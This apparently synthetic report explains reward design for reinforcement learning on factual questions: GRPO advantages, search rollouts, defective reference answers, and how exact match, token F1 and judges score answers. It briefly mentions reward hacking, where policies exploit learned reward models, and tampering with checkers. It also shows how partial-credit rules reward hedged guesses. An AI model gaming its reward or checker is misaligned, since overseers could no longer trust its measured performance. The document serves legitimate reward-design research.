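# Designing rewards for reinforcement learning when answers depend on documents or knowledge graphs

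## What a verifiable reward is, and what changes when the answer lies in a source

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) further trains a pretrained language model. The model attempts a question several times, an automatic procedure scores each attempt, and the training algorithm updates the model's weights to make the better attempts more likely. In an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the scores come from a reward model, a separate network trained to predict which responses people prefer. RLVR replaces the reward model with a check, such as whether the final number is right or whether a program passes its tests. Researchers first applied RLVR to mathematics and code, and later to questions about the world, such as who held an office in a given year. Checking an answer to such a question means comparing it with a record, so the reward can be no more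 reliable than the record and the comparison.

### The training loop

The language model being trained is called the *policy*. For each question, it produces a group of complete attempts, called *rollouts*, which differ because it picks each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random. A *verifier* then computes a reward for each rollout, commonly 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. The verifier can be a string comparison, a test suite, a database query or another language model, which is called a *judge* in this role.

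A reward means little by itself. If the policy answers a question correctly every time, another 1 carries no information about what to change. Training therefore works with the *advantage*, which measures how far a rollout's reward lies above or below the reward one would have expected. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, takes its expectation from the other rollouts for the same question. Write m for the mean of the group's rewards and s for their standard deviation. A rollout with reward r then has the advantage

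$$A = \frac{r - m}{s}$$

If three of eight rollouts receive a reward of 1 and the other five receive 0, the mean reward is 3/8 = 0.375 and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625) ≈ 0.484. Each rewarded rollout then has an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484 ≈ +1.29, and each of the others has −0.375/0.484 ≈ −0.77. Dividing by seven instead of eight when computing the standard deviation changes these advantages to about +1.21 and −0.72. *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention among the factors that affect the estimate.

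The update then raises the probability of tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in the rest. When the reward depends only on the final answer, every token the policy wrote in a rollout gets the same advantage, including those in an early search query. Clipping limits the change by removing the incentive to move a probability beyond a set ratio of its old value. A penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, also keeps the policy close to an earlier copy of itself. The loop then repeats with new questions. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, was trained for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 rollouts per question.

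GRPO compares rewards only within a group, so when all eight rollouts in a group receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal, whether the answers were all right or all wrong. If only one of the eight is rewarded, its advantage is about +2.65, so a rare success has a large effect on the update. The calculation is the same whether or not the rollout deserved its reward. Gupta and Joshi (2026) observe in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including mistakes.

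### From sums and unit tests to records

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) gave the method its name. Tülu 3 is an open recipe for turning a pretrained model into an assistant, and its last stage used a reward function that returned 10 for a correct response and 0 otherwise. That stage used about 30,000 prompts of three kinds: grade-school word problems (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH), and instructions with a constraint that a program can check. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the GSM8K score rose from 84.3 to 87.6 and MATH from 42.0 to 43.7. The score on PopQA, a test of factual recall that this stage did not reward, went from 29.3 to 29.1. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats the stage as a precursor of reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1.

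DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, then ran the loop at much larger scale. One model, R1-Zero, started from a pretrained model and had no worked solutions to imitate. A rule checked the boxed final answer to mathematics problems, and a compiler ran code against test cases. The developers did not use learned reward models for these tasks because they had seen policies exploit such models in long runs. This is *reward hacking*, which means raising the measured reward without doing the intended task better. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but the developers reported that it remained limited in writing and in open-domain question answering, where questions can be on any subject and come without a document to read.

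Training on mathematics also relies on stored answers. Lambert and colleagues extracted the last number from each GSM8K response and compared it with the dataset's label. But anyone who doubts such a label can redo the calculation. Similarly, a unit test can miss a bug, but it does run the program being checked. A question such as "Who was mayor of this town in 1987?" can't be answered by calculation, so the verifier must consult a record. The record may be a passage in a *corpus* (a fixed collection of documents), a *reference answer* that somebody took from such a passage and stored, or an entry in a *knowledge graph* (a store of facts as triples of head entity, relation and tail entity). Records go out of date and contain gaps and misprints. A question can also have two correct answers, for example when a town changes mayors in June. Even a verifier that works as designed will pass these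 problems on to the reward.

Even when the record is correct, comparing an answer with it is harder than in arithmetic. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that 60.3% of real mathematics exam questions had a single numerical answer that a rule could verify, compared with 45.4% of exam questions across many subjects. The rest need a looser comparison, and often a judge.

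### Search inside the rollout

A policy that answers factual questions from its weights alone can use only what it learned in earlier training. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, March 2025) lets the policy search for outside text while it works on an answer. The policy reasons and, when it lacks a fact, writes a query between two markers. Generation stops at the closing marker while the system runs the query against a 2018 snapshot of Wikipedia and inserts the three best-matching passages into the rollout. The policy then continues, and the cycle repeats until it writes a final answer or reaches the limit on actions. The training questions came from Natural Questions, which contains mostly single-fact questions, and HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document.

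A rollout now contains both text the policy generated and text it retrieved, and the update should apply only to the generated text. Jin and colleagues therefore masked the retrieved tokens, so the policy still reads them but they don't count toward the loss or the KL penalty. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues, 2026) explains that without the mask, training would teach the policy to predict corpus text it did not generate. Across seven question-answering datasets, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 0.431 with the mask and 0.343 without it. Retrieving passages once and answering from them, with no reinforcement learning, averaged 0.304, and reinforcement learning without search averaged 0.276.

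Those runs used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm that trains a second network to predict the expected reward, whereas GRPO uses a group average. The same base model scored 0.350 with GRPO. An instruction-tuned version did slightly better with GRPO (0.396) than with PPO (0.385), so neither algorithm was consistently better. GRPO learned faster, but its reward collapsed late in training.

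Search-R1 uses a simple exact-match reward, which is 1 if the final answer, after normalisation, is the same string as the reference answer and 0 otherwise. This is an *outcome reward*, meaning that it depends only on the final answer and not on the queries, passages or reasoning. A policy that answers correctly from memory therefore gets the same reward as one that finds the answer by searching.

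A *process reward* gives credit for steps along the way, such as searches, citations or intermediate facts. *$S^3$-R1* (2026) argues for one because a rollout that makes three perfect searches but combines the results wrongly can otherwise receive a zero, which penalises the searches along with the mistake. It instead averages exact match with the share of the known relevant documents that the rollout retrieved. A rollout that finds them all but answers wrongly gets (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5, though this is still one number for the whole rollout. *DeepSeekMath* describes a finer version for mathematics, in which a model scores each reasoning step and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores of the steps that end at or after it. Different parts of one rollout can therefore get different advantages. Both versions need something besides the final answer to check against. For searches, this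 is a list of the relevant documents, which can be incomplete just as an answer key can.

### Agreement, support and truth

The average of 0.431 is the rate at which final answers matched the stored ones. It measures *agreement* with a reference answer, which is one of three things that a reward for a factual question might track. The second is *support*, whether the *evidence* (the available passages or graph facts) backs the answer. The third is *truth*, whether the answer describes the world correctly. Designers usually want to reward truth but have to reward it indirectly, through agreement or support.

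The question of who was mayor in 1987 shows how they can differ. Suppose a local history names Adams, but Baker held the office all that year, as the council minutes record. Someone writes the question from the history and stores "Adams" as the reference answer. Four rollouts then attempt the question.

| What the rollout does | Agrees with the reference answer | Has support in what it read | True | Exact-match reward |
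|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the history, answers Adams | yes | yes | no | 1 |
| Reads the minutes, answers Adams | yes | no | no | 1 |
| Reads the minutes, answers Baker | no | yes | yes | 0 |
| Finds nothing useful, answers Baker | no | no | yes | 0 |

The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each Adams rollout gets an advantage of +1 and each Baker rollout gets −1. The update makes the false answer more likely and discourages both the search that found the minutes and the correct reading of them. Rewarding answers that a source supports would fix only part of this problem. It would reward the rollout that read the minutes and answered Baker, but also the one that read the history and answered Adams.

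*Chaining the Evidence* (2026) uses an outcome reward based on agreement. A judge is prompted to accept a final answer that matches the stored correct answer, with a small margin for numerical problems. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) has a reward closer to support. Each agent holds some of the facts, and part of its private-answer reward is the probability that its chosen option is the best one given those facts. That part doesn't compare the choice with the true best option, so a wrong option can score well if the agent's facts favour it. This seems a reasonable way to reward an agent that has seen only some of the facts, provided that nobody reads the score as accuracy.

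Better judges do not ensure that a response matching the reference answer is true. Su and colleagues found that two large models, given expert-written reference answers, reached nearly the same verdicts on which responses were correct, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) above 0.86 for mathematics and above 0.88 for the mixed subjects. This is encouraging evidence that models can match responses to reference answers, but it does not show that the experts' answers were right, since the two models would presumably have agreed just as well if those answers had been wrong.

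The same distinction determines what counts as an error. Gupta and Joshi separate the reward the designer intends from the reward the verifier gives. A *false positive* is a wrong response that the verifier rewards, and a *false negative* is a correct response that it rejects. The table for the mayor question holds two false positives and two false negatives if the designer intends to reward truth, but no errors if the designer intends to reward agreement with the local history. An error rate for a factual reward therefore means little until its author states the standard, and a rate computed from the same answer key as the reward will miss every error in the key.

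### Where the reward can go wrong

When an answer lies in a source, faults can enter at four places: the source itself, the question and reference answer made from it, the evidence available during the rollout, and the verifier. Gupta and Joshi give a different list for RLVR in general: wrong reference labels, faulty answer extraction, the checker, and access that lets the policy tamper with the checker. Their material comes mostly from mathematics and code, so their list omits the underlying source and search results.

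The *source* can be wrong, as the local history is, or it can lack the answer or be out of date. The Wikipedia snapshot in Search-R1 dates from 2018, so a policy that searches it for the current holder of an office will at best find who held it then. An answer can therefore be fully supported by the corpus and still be years out of date.

A sound source can still yield a bad *question and reference answer*. If the town changed mayors in June 1987 and the answer key lists only one name, the other name is correct but earns zero reward. Gupta and Joshi report that one study used a model's rejected answers as deliberately wrong labels, then found that 16.4% of them were correct, because the reference answers were incomplete or the equivalence check had failed. In a sample of tasks that require turning a plain-language question into a database query, 62% had annotation errors.

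During the rollout, the policy can use only the *evidence* that reaches it. If each query returns three passages, a decisive document ranked fourth is left out. Practical compromises reduce the evidence further. Jayadas and colleagues had to replace an exact search index with a compressed one because the exact index timed out under the training load. In their informal check, the compressed index achieved 96 to 99% of the exact index's recall among the top ten passages. They also capped each rollout at 10 turns and 8,192 tokens, and the token cap often cut rollouts short early in training. A careful search can therefore earn zero reward, even though a lucky guess from memory would earn the full reward.

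Finally, the *verifier* may fail to make the comparison. A string rule can treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) documents another failure in KnowRL, a method whose reward includes a term for factual accuracy. That term fetches Wikipedia pages by title. Free-form prompts have no title, so the term provided no signal on them, and the model trained only on the rest of the reward.

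All four faults reach the optimiser as the same kind of number attached to a rollout. A zero for "Baker" might come from an error in the history, a misreading by the person who wrote the question, or a rule that required the mayor's full name, and the advantage is identical in each case. The repairs have little in common. Adding the council minutes to the corpus would not change the stored answer, "Adams", and a more accurate judge would only reject "Baker" more reliably.

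## Making questions and reference answers from documents and knowledge graphs

A verifier needs questions with stored answers to compare against. People can write these while reading documents, or a program can generate them from the triples of a knowledge graph, usually with a language model to turn the triples into sentences. Each method guarantees something about the stored answer, such as that it appears in a particular passage or in the graph, but rarely that it is true today or that it is the only correct answer.

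### Questions that people wrote

Natural Questions pairs queries that people typed into Google with answers that annotators marked on a Wikipedia page. Crowdworkers wrote each HotpotQA question from two linked paragraphs. In both datasets, a person saw the answer in a passage, which is good evidence that the passage supports it. But an annotator who has read one or two pages can't know whether another page supports a different answer.

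MuSiQue chains single-fact questions, called *hops*, so that the answer to one fills a gap in the next. Each hop has a paragraph marked as its support, but the guarantee that this paragraph answers the question is weaker here because some hops began as graph triples. *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026) found that 2,304 of the 6,404 sub-questions in MuSiQue's development set were shorthand such as "Learjet 60 ≫ manufacturer". When search retrieved the marked paragraph, a judge considered the hop answerable in 81.7% of 3,275 cases. The paper attributes the rest to paragraphs that don't answer the sub-question by themselves, though some may be mistakes by the judge. When search missed the marked paragraph, the judge still considered 15.0% of 3,129 hops answerable, because another passage contained the fact. A process reward for retrieving the marked paragraphs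 would therefore give no credit for some good evidence and would reward some that is insufficient.

### Questions generated from a graph

*DeepDive* (Lu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) generates questions meant to be too hard for a simple search. It walks randomly for five to nine steps through a public source, either KILT (Wikipedia) or AMiner (academic publications). It considers only nodes with four to eight outgoing links, since very popular nodes make answers predictable and sparse ones make the path hard to extend. From these, a language model picks the node that best fits the path so far. The answer is an attribute of the last node, such as a date or a place. Another model then writes the question and blurs its details, for example by turning a date into a range.

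GPT-4o, with basic search, attempts each question four times, and the program discards any question that GPT-4o solves at least once. The paper reports 3,250 remaining question-answer pairs (its introduction gives 3,090), of which 2,234 were used for reinforcement learning. Training on these pairs raised a model's accuracy from 7.5% to 12.0% on 266 questions from BrowseComp, a test of hard-to-find web facts. Training the same initial model on HotpotQA instead raised its accuracy to 9.2%.

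The graph guarantees that the last node has the stored attribute, but each detail the model blurs may make the question match other entities as well. A long path also does not force a long search. *Chaining the Evidence*, which reused the DeepDive pairs, warns that a policy can reach the stored answer while ignoring some of the question's constraints.

The difficulty filter also tends to raise the share of questions with wrong reference answers, because GPT-4o fails on those as well as on hard questions. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 of 1,000 candidates have a wrong reference answer, which GPT-4o never matches, and that it solves 80% of the other 900 at least once. The filter keeps 180 sound questions and all 100 faulty ones, so the faulty share rises from 10% to 36%. Any filter that keeps only the questions a model fails tends to have this effect.

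Lu and colleagues built a separate set of 3,272 questions with human annotators, who worked with a search-equipped model and discarded any question that the model answered wrongly or that had several plausible answers. A model trained on this set scored 22.2% on the full BrowseComp, compared with 15.3% for one trained on the graph questions. But the annotators imitated BrowseComp's questions, so cleaner answers may account for only part of the gain.

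If no knowledge graph exists, one can be built from documents. In *Knowledge-to-Verification* (K2V), Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model extract entities and relations from texts on agriculture, law and medicine. Their program then sampled two triples that shared an entity, hid one of the three entities, and had the model write the rest as a sentence with a blank. The hidden entity's name is the reference answer, so a string-matching rule can score responses. K2V also scores the reasoning, using a checklist. Building the graph took 201 of the 282 GPU hours needed to make the data.

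Two doctoral students compared 200 entities and 200 relations from the K2V graph with the source text and found that 97.0% of the entities and 95.5% of the relations were consistent with it. If errors are independent, the three entities and two relations in a question all match the source text with probability 0.97³ × 0.955² ≈ 0.83, though not every error would spoil the answer. The students checked the graph only against the text, so they would not have caught mistakes in the text itself. The construction also doesn't check whether another entity fits the blank. In "The drug ___ lowers blood pressure and can cause a dry cough", the reference answer might be lisinopril, but enalapril and ramipril fit equally well.

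Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem of matching names, because the verifier only has to compare a letter. Kansal and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, had a language model write 24,660 four-option questions from paths of one to three triples. The triples came from a graph based on the Unified Medical Language System, a standard collection of medical concepts. Each path is certain to exist in the graph, but the model's clinical story may not agree with the path, and the other three options may not be wrong. One sample question describes a patient with an intestinal tumour and low antibody levels. The stored answer attributes the low levels to antibody loss through the gut, from chronic diarrhoea and "complement hyperactivation", yet the case gives normal levels of the complement proteins C3 and C4. Normal levels may not rule out that explanation, but a clinician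 could reasonably object to it.

### Building one question from three triples

Take the town from the earlier example, where Baker was mayor throughout 1987 although a local history names Adams, and call it Northwick. An invented graph contains this path:

- (Mercer Hall, architect, Ellen Marsh)
- (Ellen Marsh, born in, Northwick)
- (Northwick, mayor, Thomas Baker)

The path becomes the question "Who was mayor of the town where the architect of Mercer Hall was born?", and the tail of the last triple becomes the reference answer. The designer replaces "Mercer Hall" with "a concert hall that opened in the 1960s" to make the search harder.

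This draft needs a check for a *unique answer*. Let H be the set of halls that fit the description. The answers that the graph allows are

$$A = \{z : \text{architect}(h,x),\ \text{born in}(x,y),\ \text{mayor}(y,z)\ \text{for some } h \in H,\ x,\ y\}$$

and A should have one member. It has many, because the graph lists dozens of halls from the 1960s and Northwick has had a long line of mayors. "A copper-roofed concert hall that opened in 1964" reduces H to Mercer Hall, and a date will deal with the mayors. The wording can still undo this work. If a language model changes "where the architect was born" to "the architect's home town" and Marsh grew up elsewhere, the question acquires a second answer that the query did not count.

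Such conventions are hard to specify even by hand. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected set of questions about long documents, describes a question about a company's "total debt" that had several defensible answers. Rewording the question to ask for all debt plus all lease liabilities settled whether to count leases, but made it unclear whether to count $41 million of short-term borrowings that appeared only in a note. The final wording names the balance sheet lines to use.

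The *date* in the mayor question should be a single day, such as 1 March 1987, because a town can change mayors partway through a year. If the question asks for "the current mayor" instead, the reference answer becomes wrong when a new mayor takes office.

The designer also stores *aliases*, the forms that should count as the same answer, such as "Tom Baker" and "T. Baker". *A²Search* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to group them, for instance joining "five" with "5" and an abbreviation with a full name. Short forms need care because different people can share them. If a different T. Baker was mayor of a neighbouring town, a policy that took the wrong path and answered "T. Baker" could get the reward.

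The policy also needs evidence it can retrieve, so the corpus it searches should contain at least one passage that states each triple. If the corpus contains the local history but lacks the council minutes, a careful search ends at Adams. A simple test is to give a person or a strong model only the retrieved passages and see whether the passages lead to Baker. Evidence can be missing because of a simple filing mistake. Ten questions in MMLongBench-Doc referred to a document for which the published collection supplied a different file under the same name.

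Finally, the *difficulty* should leave some rollouts right and others wrong, since otherwise every advantage in the group is zero. If the policy answers correctly with probability p and rollouts are independent, a group of eight has mixed results with probability

$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$$

With eight rollouts per question, the chance of getting both right and wrong answers is 99% if the policy's success rate p is 0.5, 57% if p is 0.1 or 0.9, and 8% if p is 0.01. The estimate of p has to come from the policy being trained, and it goes out of date as training proceeds. Yuan and colleagues handle this by generating rollouts for three times as many questions as they need during training and filtering the questions by reward. A filter like DeepDive's, which keeps questions that another model fails, can leave questions that a smaller policy almost never solves. On multiple-choice questions with four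 options, a mix of right and wrong answers is weaker evidence of suitable difficulty, because a policy that guesses at random produces such a mix 90% of the time.

The finished question is "Who, on 1 March 1987, was mayor of the town where the architect of a copper-roofed concert hall that opened in 1964 was born?" Its record contains the answer, its aliases, the three triples, a passage for each triple, and the date someone last checked them. If an error turns up later, the record can be used to find which part was wrong.

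### Defects in reference answers, and how common they are

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, inspected more than 1,000 questions from 16 datasets for question answering over knowledge graphs. They distinguish wrong, outdated and incomplete answers, and treat ambiguous questions separately. Another class is useful for answers that are correct according to the graph but false in the world. The examples below come from their audit, but this report classifies the last two differently.

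| Defect | Question | Stored answer | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Where did Andy Murray start playing tennis? | 2005 | A year cannot answer "where" |
| Incomplete | Which supporters are on the British coat of arms? | Lion | The unicorn is missing |
| Outdated | Who is the president of Peru now? | Ollanta Humala | His term ended in 2016 |
| Not unique | What fossil specimen dates from the Eocene? | *Darwinius masillae* | Many other fossils fit |
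| True only in the graph | How many theatre plays are mysteries? | 1 | Presumably the number that the graph labels as mysteries |

Two annotators reviewed every sampled item and settled disagreements by discussion. The table gives their results for seven of the datasets. WebQSP's questions come from search suggestions, and CWQ extends them into more complex ones.

| Dataset | Knowledge graph | Items checked | Judged correct |
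|---|---|---|---|
| WebQSP | Freebase | 100 of 1,639 | 52% |
| CWQ | Freebase | 300 of 3,531 | 49.3% |
| GrailQA | Freebase | 60 of 13,231 | 30% |
| MetaQA | WikiMovies | 60 of 39,093 | 20% (25% in the paper's text) |
| Dynamic-KGQA | YAGO | 60 of 40,000 | 45% |
| KQA Pro | FB15k and Wikidata | 60 of 11,797 | 66.7% |
| FreeBaseQA | Freebase | 60 of 3,996 | 98.7% |

Samples of this size leave wide margins of error, roughly 10 percentage points either way for WebQSP, 6 for CWQ and up to 13 for a dataset with 60 items. The remaining 48% of WebQSP includes poor questions as well as wrong answers. Some verdicts are strict, such as flagging a question about what Scoville units measure because "spiciness" is as good an answer as the stored "pungency". The auditors also had a reason to look hard for faults, because their paper introduces a replacement dataset. Even so, WebQSP and CWQ look too unreliable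 to use as a reward without repair. Age explains part of the problem, since Freebase stopped receiving updates around 2016. FreeBaseQA uses the same graph and did far better, but its questions are mostly simple trivia, and GPT-4o answered 90% of them without the graph.

For question sets built on Wikipedia text, the best large-scale estimate is of how often a question has more than one answer. Zhang, Niu and colleagues took 49,938 questions from MuSiQue, Natural Questions and 2WikiMultiHopQA, and had five search models attempt each question 16 times. They removed answers equivalent to the reference answer, had four other models vote on whether the evidence in the rollout supported each remaining answer, and kept those with enough votes. Their pipeline found at least one alternative answer for 19.0% of all the questions and 27.6% of those from MuSiQue.

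Models made these judgments, so some of the alternatives may be wrong. The method can also miss defects, because it ignores all of a model's rollouts for a question if none of the 16 matched the reference answer, on the assumption that the model probably couldn't solve the question. If the reference answer is wrong, this rule can discard the rollouts that would have exposed the error. For 13.2% of the questions, no rollout from any model matched, and the figures don't separate hard questions from those with faulty reference answers.

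Human audits of other text-based sets find fewer problems than the graph audit, but still enough to matter:

- MMLongBench-Doc-V2 changed 106 of 1,082 annotations (9.8%), including 64 answers and 38 questions. Each change comes with a quotation or a calculation. The other 976 are identical to the original, which does not prove them right.
- *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a set of factual questions in Korean, had experts review 1,164 questions that had already passed a comparison between crowdsourcing platforms. They rejected 226 (19.4%), so agreement between crowdworkers was a poor substitute for expertise.
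- *Evaluation of retrieval-based QA on QUEST-LOFT* (2025) found faults in both directions: some stored answers lacked support, and some correct ones were missing. The evaluators pooled the stored answers with the models' answers and checked every candidate by hand, but gave no overall error rate.

Storing several answers helps only if the list is right. AmbigQA, for example, gives a rewritten question and an answer for each reading of an ambiguous question. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) reports that some AmbigQA questions have only one answer as originally worded, and others are missing a valid reading or include a false answer. The paper repaired 96 questions and wrote four new ones. The 96 were chosen deliberately, so they can't be used to estimate the dataset's overall error rate.

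Generated questions can also sound natural but have answers that are hard to check. In *DEEPAMBIGQA* (2025), three annotators rated 90 synthetic ambiguous questions slightly more natural on average (2.91) than 90 unambiguous ones (2.86), but they agreed only moderately on whether the ambiguous questions' answers were correct, even though they had to check only part of each answer.

Querying the graph can improve generated answers by catching errors. For their replacement dataset, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues had a language model write a question, its answers, the supporting triples and a query in SPARQL, a language for searching graphs. A program ran the query and kept the item if the results matched the model's answers. If they differed, another model could revise the query up to three times. This process reduced 15,451 questions to 10,787, and a manual check found 289 of 300 (96.3%) correct.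 However, the revising model can change the query until it returns the stored answer without making it match the question. The manual check suggests that this was uncommon, although the same team built and checked the dataset.

### Missing triples and false statements

A query returns only what the graph contains. Concluding that nothing else is true requires the *closed-world assumption*, which treats any fact missing from the data as false. That suits a payroll, which lists every employee, but most knowledge graphs contain only what their builders happened to collect. The *open-world assumption* treats the truth of a missing triple as unknown.

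K2V estimates how much a graph can omit even from its own source. A judge estimated that the extraction had captured 66.9% of the entities and 72.5% of the relations in 1,000 pieces of text, though these figures are rough because the judge was the same model that built the graph. Suppose a question has two true answers, and the graph contains the reference answer and has a 0.725 probability of containing the other. A query would then find only the reference answer 27.5% of the time, making it look unique. If Mercer Hall had a second architect whom the graph omits, the check on the mayor question would pass and a correct answer could earn zero.

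The problem grows when a generator uses only part of the graph. Dynamic-KGQA generates questions from small samples of YAGO. One question asks for an American professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who worked in the city where Charles V. Bardeen died, and its reference answer is E. Ray Stevens. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues point out that any American professor there would fit. Querying the whole graph can find other valid answers that the sample left out, but not those missing from the graph itself.

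Missing triples also make *negative examples* unreliable. A common method is to swap one entity in a true triple for another and label the result false if the graph doesn't contain it. For example, (Ellen Marsh, designed, Mercer Hall) might become (Ellen Marsh, designed, Northwick Library), but she may well have designed the library too. A verifier trained on such examples would learn to reject true claims, and one tested on them would be marked wrong for accepting true claims.

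Wrong options in a multiple-choice question (*distractors*) have the same weakness. If each of three distractors independently has a 5% chance of being true, then 1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14% of questions have more than one correct option. A rollout that picks a true distractor gets no reward. Making distractors more plausible to discourage guessing probably raises the risk. In *Healthy LLMs?* (2025), reviewers checked 800 multiple-choice questions on UK public health guidance and found that deciding when a challenging distractor becomes an equally valid answer took judgement. They reviewed the first 150 questions in pairs to agree on a standard, then reviewed the other 650 individually.

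Some negatives are safer. A person has only one place of birth, so a reliable record of Northwick rules out other places, unless the alternative is a district of Northwick or the county around it. A complete list of mayors with dates rules out everyone else on a given day. Designers sometimes assume that if a graph lists one value for any relation, it lists them all. This is called the *local closed-world assumption*, and it works for birthplaces but fails for an architect's buildings or a drug's side effects.

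Another option is to invent the facts. *REALHOP* (2026) gives MuSiQue questions newly coined answers that can't be found in the original text, and adds competing sentences that should not lead to the answer. Two annotators checked 100 items, and a third settled their five disagreements. Two items were faulty because a pronoun referred to the wrong thing. None of the competing sentences gave the stored answer. Invented facts make the set of true answers much easier to control, so they suit rewards for reading and search, but a policy can't learn real-world facts from them.

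## Scoring a short answer against a reference answer

When a question has a reference answer, the verifier must check whether the policy's answer means the same thing. Even for a name, a date or a number, the choice of comparison method changes which rollouts the update reinforces, and published experiments give conflicting results about which method trains the better policy.

### Three string rules and a judge

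Designers commonly use three rules to compare the answer string with the reference. Each takes the text between the policy's answer markers and normalises it, typically by lowercasing it and deleting punctuation, articles and extra spaces.

*Exact match*, which Search-R1 uses, accepts only an answer identical to the reference answer. *Cover match* gives 1 if the reference answer appears anywhere inside the answer. *Token F1* gives partial credit for shared words. If the answer has a words, the reference answer has b words, and they share c words, then precision P is c/a, recall R is c/b, and F1 is their harmonic mean:

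$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2c}{a+b}$$

If the record has several reference answers, exact match and cover match accept a match with any of them, and F1 is the highest score against any one of them. A judge instead reads the question, the reference answer and the policy's answer, and returns a verdict, usually 1 or 0.

Take the question "Who composed the opera *Fidelio*?", with the reference answer "Ludwig van Beethoven".

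| Answer | Correct? | Exact match | Cover match | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beethoven | yes | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Karl van Beethoven (the composer's nephew) | no | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Mozart, Haydn or Ludwig van Beethoven | no, it doesn't commit | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Ludwig van Beethoven | yes | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

Exact match makes one error here, rejecting the correct answer "Beethoven". Cover match also rejects it and wrongly accepts a list of three composers. Token F1 scores both wrong answers, the nephew and the list, above the correct surname, so any threshold low enough to accept "Beethoven" also accepts them.

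If these four answers formed one GRPO group, their advantages would be:

| Answer | Exact match | Cover match | Token F1 | A judge that makes no errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beethoven | −0.58 | −1 | −1.15 | +1 |
| Karl van Beethoven | −0.58 | −1 | −0.23 | −1 |
| Mozart, Haydn or Ludwig van Beethoven | −0.58 | +1 | −0.23 | −1 |
| Ludwig van Beethoven | +1.73 | +1 | +1.61 | +1 |

F1 is more harmful when no rollout gives the full name. If a group contains only the first three answers, exact match scores them all 0, so the policy learns nothing from them. F1 scores them 0.5, 0.67 and 0.67. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which is small here, so the correct answer gets an advantage of −1.41 and each wrong answer gets +0.71.

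Storing "Beethoven" as an alias fixes exact match in this example but makes cover match worse, because "Karl van Beethoven" contains the alias and now scores 1.

F1 also rewards some guessing. Suppose the policy gives candidate X a probability p of being right and candidate Y a probability q, and each is a single word. Answering "X" has an expected reward of p. Answering "X Y" scores 2/(2 + 1) = 2/3 if either is right, so its expected reward is 2(p + q)/3, which is more than p if q is greater than p/2. With p = 0.4 and q = 0.3, naming both raises the expected reward from 0.40 to 0.47. Under cover match, every extra guess that might be right raises the expected reward, while under exact match a list gets no reward.

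Exact match produces few false positives, but normalisation can create some. Deleting punctuation turns "-5" into "5" and "3.5" into "35", so an answer with the wrong sign or a missing decimal point can pass. Numerical answers need a parser that compares values.

The invented example is not far from what happens in practice. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*, compared token F1 with a judge's verdicts on 1,176 question-answer pairs. These are some of the mistakes they found:

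| Question | Reference answer | Policy's answer | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A composer's date of birth | 2 June 1943 | June 3, 1943 | 0.67 |
| Illustrator of an Oz book | Lauren McGraw Wagner | Laurel McGraw Wagner | 0.67 |
| An invariant group in physics | 2ℤ (the even integers) | ℤ₂ (the integers modulo 2) | 1.00 |
| Length of a river | 1472 km | 1,472 kilometres | 0 |
| Which stanza? | 2 | Second | 0 |
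| Why were there no Soviet medals in 1984? | their nations boycotted games | Boycott | 0 |

The first three answers are wrong and the last three are right. The worst false positive is the mathematical one, because word overlap ignores the order of symbols, which affects the meaning. In the river example, "1,472" should become "1472" and the answer should score 0.5, because the paper's definition removes punctuation. The program presumably split the number at the comma instead. Some of the other false negatives came from malformed stored answers, such as "eddieredmayne" for the actor Eddie Redmayne.

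### Experiments that disagree

Despite these errors, partial credit can distinguish a nearly correct answer from a nonsensical one when no rollout is exactly right. Three comparisons on policies that search have tested whether this benefit outweighs the errors.

Token F1 worked better than exact match for R1-Searcher, an early 7-billion-parameter model trained to search. Jayadas and colleagues, who summarise this result, describe it as a side experiment with a single random seed.

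Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, got the opposite result. They copied the Search-R1 set-up, including its training questions and 2018 Wikipedia, and used PPO to train two sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model family from Alibaba. They prompted the policy to search and answer without writing out its reasoning. The table shows averages over seven question-answering datasets.

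| Training reward | 7B, scored by exact match | 7B, scored by F1 | 3B, scored by exact match | 3B, scored by F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.422 | 0.496 | 0.297 | 0.352 |
| Token F1 | 0.391 | 0.471 | 0.288 | 0.350 |
| Token F1 with penalties | 0.429 | 0.525 | 0.321 | 0.400 |

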